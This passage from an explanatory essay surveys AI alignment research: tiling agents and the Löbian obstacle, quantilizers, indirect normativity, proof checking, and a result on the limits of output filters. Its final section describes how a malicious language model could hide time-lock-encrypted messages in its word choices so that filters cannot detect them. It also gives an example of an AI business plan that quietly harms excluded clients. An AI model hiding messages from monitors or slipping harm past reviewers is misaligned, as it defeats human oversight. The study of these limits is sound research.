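Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to formalise this reasoning in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very like itself, which approve further agents in turn, like a tile repeated across a floor. Fallenstein and Soares continued the work in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), aiming to make an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent than it is.

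Researchers started with formal proof because engineers use it where failure would do serious harm, for example in autopilot software. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. It could try to show that its successor's actions will be safe by reasoning that the successor uses the same kind of proof and that such proofs are reliable, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb blocks this argument.

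Let T be a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T can prove φ anyway. For example, let φ be "0 = 1". Because 0 = 1 is false, the statement is then equivalent to "T never proves 0 = 1". If T could prove this, it could also prove 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

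Suppose a parent agent and its successor both act only on proofs in T, and let C(b) mean that action b is safe.

1. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that if the successor does b, then T proves C(b).
2. To approve the successor, the parent has to prove that if the successor does b, then b is safe.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs □C(b) → C(b).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T can already prove safe.
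5. The parent therefore can't use this argument for all actions at once. It would have to find a separate proof for each one, which is the work it wanted the successor to do.

This is called the Löbian obstacle. The van program avoids it because its last step checks the route for the bridge directly instead of looking for a proof that the route avoids the bridge, and T can prove that such a simple check works.

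People can also partly avoid it, because they can assume that whatever T proves is true without requiring a proof of this in T. The problem arises when an agent has to make the same assumption about its successor, the successor has to make it about its own successor, and so on.

### Ways round the obstacle

One way is to give the parent a stronger formal system than its successor. If T₂ can prove that T₁ is consistent, an agent that uses T₂ can trust a T₁ proof of any claim that a finite calculation could refute if it were false. But the successor, which uses T₁, must give its own successor a still weaker system. An agent that starts with a chain of 100 systems can build 99 generations, each with weaker logic than the last, even though the agents are meant to improve.

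Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, used a similar idea in HOL4, a working program that checks proofs. They implemented the rule "if φ is provable, then φ". To justify this trust in the system's proofs, they had to assume something from outside the system, that there exists a large cardinal, a kind of infinite set so big that the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it exists. This assumption lets them build a model of the proof system inside itself, in which everything provable is true.

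Fallenstein and Soares divided the agent into a suggester and a verifier. The suggester can be any program that proposes actions with proofs, and the verifier allows an action only if its proof is valid. People then don't have to understand the suggester, but the verifier still meets the Löbian obstacle when the action is to build another verifier. *a simple model of the loebstacle* instead lets every agent in an endless sequence use the same system. Each agent can continue, quit or explode, and should continue. In the post's first case, the agents fail to trust their successors. To succeed, they have to find special proofs that get around the obstacle.

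Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. According to MIRI's agenda, many of the same obstacles reappear in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, have since sketched some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. They define trust as not wanting to modify another agent when given the chance. Leaving out the technical conditions, their main argument is:

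1. An agent could modify itself so that its later self is bound to take some action x.
2. The most it could gain in this way is max E[u | x], the expected utility of the best action it could force.
3. The agent knows that its later self will pick an action with the highest expected utility, but not which action that will be.
4. If it expects this choice to be worth at least max E[u | x], it gains nothing by forcing one.

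The fourth step is the lower bound on a capable agent's performance, applied to the agent's own later self.

The argument can fail when decisions have to be coordinated. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice and then presses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it makes each choice separately and thinks there is a chance p that its other choice is green, green is worth $10p and red is worth $5(1 − p), so it will press red whenever p is below one third. It would do better to bind itself to green in advance, which gives it a reason to modify itself even though its goal will not change.

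To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues assume that the agent has no such coordination problems. They also assume that each modification changes only one later decision. The most awkward assumption is that the agent knows how good its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you have found it, and admit that it almost violates the principle they set out to respect.

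The next step would be a theorem for agents that are uncertain about the results of their own calculations. Demski and colleagues have only conjectures about how to prove one, and they expect even that theorem to be "woefully unrealistic". After more than a decade, research on tiling has shown what an agent would need to know to trust its successor, but nobody can yet use it to certify a real AI system.

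### Quantilizers

A different way to get a general guarantee is to ask less of the system. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, which picks one of the better actions instead of the best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a maximiser that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer works as follows:

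1. People choose a probability distribution γ over actions that they consider reasonably safe, such as the actions that human traders take.
2. The system ranks the actions by expected score.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability in γ.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability in γ.

Let c(a) be the cost of action a, which may be any harm that the score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. If the quantilizer keeps an action, that action's probability rises from γ(a) to γ(a)/q. The probability of every other action falls to zero. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

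expected cost = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × (expected cost under γ),

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a. With q at 1%, the expected cost is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If the cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, and a human trader's action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000.

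The designers don't have to know which actions are dangerous, or even what the danger is. In the earlier example of a million plans, ten of which score highest because of a flaw in the proxy, a full search always picks a flawed plan. If all the plans are equally likely under γ, a 1% quantilizer picks at random from the best 10,000. All ten flawed plans are among them, but the chance of picking one is 0.1%.

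A quantilizer gives up some of the score in return. If the honest plans in that example have scores spread evenly from 0 to 80, those in the top 1% average about 79.6, only 0.4 below the best honest plan. But the loss can be very large when good actions are rare. Suppose γ covers only the arrangements of spheres in 11 dimensions that mathematicians had published before AlphaEvolve. The best had 592 spheres, so no quantilizer based on γ could find AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593.

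The matching claim also fails for quantilizers, by design. Someone whose plan is better than 99.9% of plans drawn from γ will beat a 1% quantilizer about nine times in ten. A smaller q raises the typical score but weakens the guarantee. The table assumes a one-in-a-million chance of disaster under γ and measures optimisation in bits relative to γ.

| q | Least optimisation | Highest possible chance of disaster |
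|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 bits | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 20 bits | no useful limit |

Each extra bit of optimisation doubles the limit on the risk. A quantilizer therefore suits tasks in which a fairly good action is enough.

The bound also depends on how well people know the risk under γ. To be 95% sure that an action's chance of causing a disaster is below one in a million, they would have to observe about three million actions without a disaster. The bound covers only one action, and the risk grows with the number of actions. If each action has a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, 10,000 actions will cause one disaster on average.

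Quantilizing a long plan one step at a time can make harm much more likely. Suppose the harm comes only from a particular combination of ten steps. If the system quantilizes each step at 1%, that combination could become 100^10, or 10^20, times as likely as under γ. To keep the factor at 100, the system has to rank and sample whole ten-step plans.

Finally, costs must not be negative. If half the actions in γ do £1,000 of harm and the other half do £1,000 of good, the average cost is zero. The top 1% by score could still all be harmful, and multiplying the average cost by 100 would not reveal this.

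### A goal that the system has to work out

Paul Christiano's proposal relies on a system's strength instead of restraining it. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tried to define a good goal precisely without listing what is good. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to work out what an AI should value, rather than the values themselves.

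Christiano's goal is a mathematical quantity, U. In principle, a computer could find U by running a program that involves working out what hypothetical people would decide. The program would take far too long to run, so the system would have to reason about U without computing it. Mathematicians often do this. For example, nobody can write out 7 raised to the power 10^100, but its last digit must be 1, because 7^4 = 2,401 ends in 1 and 10^100 is a multiple of 4.

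People can already see that the hypothetical people would probably reject a plan that killed everyone, so U should be low for that plan. If the matching claim is right that the system is at least as good as people at reasoning about U, the system should also conclude that U is low for it, and might work out much that people can't. The designers would need to trust that U was the right function and that the system could estimate it well, but they would not need to predict its plans.

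Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

Christiano later doubted that an AI capable of gaining power could necessarily reason about such an abstract definition. An AI could be excellent at business, engineering and persuasion but poor at working out what hypothetical people would decide after a very long calculation. It could then gain power without being able to work out what it was supposed to do with it. He also worried, though less, that the hypothetical people would be so unlike real people that they might reach bad conclusions.

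Christiano later helped develop a version that defines the goal through questions a power-seeking AI should find easier, such as how real people, protected by their AI, would judge their own future. A reader objected that this version might still ask about people in very unlikely futures, and that the AI could gain power without learning to predict them. Christiano replied that he had in mind people very similar to those who would actually exist. Both versions assume that an AI skilled at gaining power will also have the skill to understand the goal, and uneven abilities would weaken that assumption.

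### Checking the answer instead

People can often check the system's output instead of trusting the system. A dispatcher can measure a route's length in seconds without knowing how the program found it. A computer can check an arrangement of 593 spheres around a central sphere by confirming that each one touches the central one and that none of the 175,528 pairs overlap.

Formal proofs are especially easy to check. A proof checker accepts a line only if it is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The checker can be a short program that many people have inspected, even when the system that writes the proof is enormous and impossible to understand. When the system from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge proved its rules for six-state Turing machines in 2026, people could accept the rules without having predicted them or trusting the system.

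People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. A valid proof that a program never crosses bridge 12 doesn't help if the weak bridge is number 21. A bug in the checker could also make it accept an invalid proof, and a system that searches for anything the checker will accept might find that bug.

Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) extends this approach to programs that modify themselves. Such programs have been hard to verify because a modification can change the meaning of the code while it is running. Amin proposes that every modification must come with a proof. If the original program has some property and each accepted modification provably preserves it, the program will still have that property after any number of modifications, even if nobody foresaw them.

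The Löbian obstacle does not arise if the checker never changes, because people have decided in advance to trust its logic and the program never has to prove that the logic is sound. But the program then can't replace the checker with one that uses stronger logic. That seems a minor limitation for most purposes, since the program can still improve everything else.

Checking is much harder when the harm depends on consequences that nobody can calculate. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some cases no efficient filter can tell a language model's harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve.

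For example, starting with 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut to the last result. Ten squarings give 2^1024, and because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, they can replace 1,024 with its remainder after dividing by 60, which is 4, and 2^4 = 16. Cryptographers believe that when the primes are hundreds of digits long, anyone who doesn't know them has to do all the squarings one after another, and there can be far too many to finish.

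Ball and colleagues use such puzzles to hide messages in ordinary text:

1. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose between possible next words, such as "big" and "large".
2. A malicious version replaces the random numbers with an encrypted message, and locks the key in a time-lock puzzle.
3. The encrypted message looks random, so the text looks exactly like the original model's.
4. The harmfulness of the text depends on the hidden message.
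5. A filter can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish the two models' outputs.

A cautious filter could block everything it was unsure of, but it would then block the harmless model's text just as often.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the harm depends on a message no realistic computer could read. Ball and colleagues describe harm as determined by nature, through a rule that neither the model nor the filter can consult. But most dangerous text, such as instructions for making a bomb, has to be readable by someone to do damage, and Ball and colleagues accept that filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore rules out a filter that works for every model and every kind of harm, but it does not rule out one that reliably catches bomb-making instructions.

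They also prove related results about filters that inspect users' requests. They concede that the models they construct for those proofs are contrived, but consider them a useful warning because contrived weaknesses sometimes become real. For example, experts had regarded a flaw in programs on the Ethereum network as a theoretical curiosity until attackers used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

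Ball and colleagues conclude that nobody can make an AI safe just by adding filters, without access to its internal workings. This is right if "safe" means that the filters are guaranteed to work on every possible model. But the theorem shows only that some models would defeat a filter, so people who know how a model was built might have good reason to think it is not one of them.

The same work gives a more ordinary example, with no hidden message. An AI writes a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. A manager can read the whole plan, check all the sums and still approve it without noticing whom it would harm.
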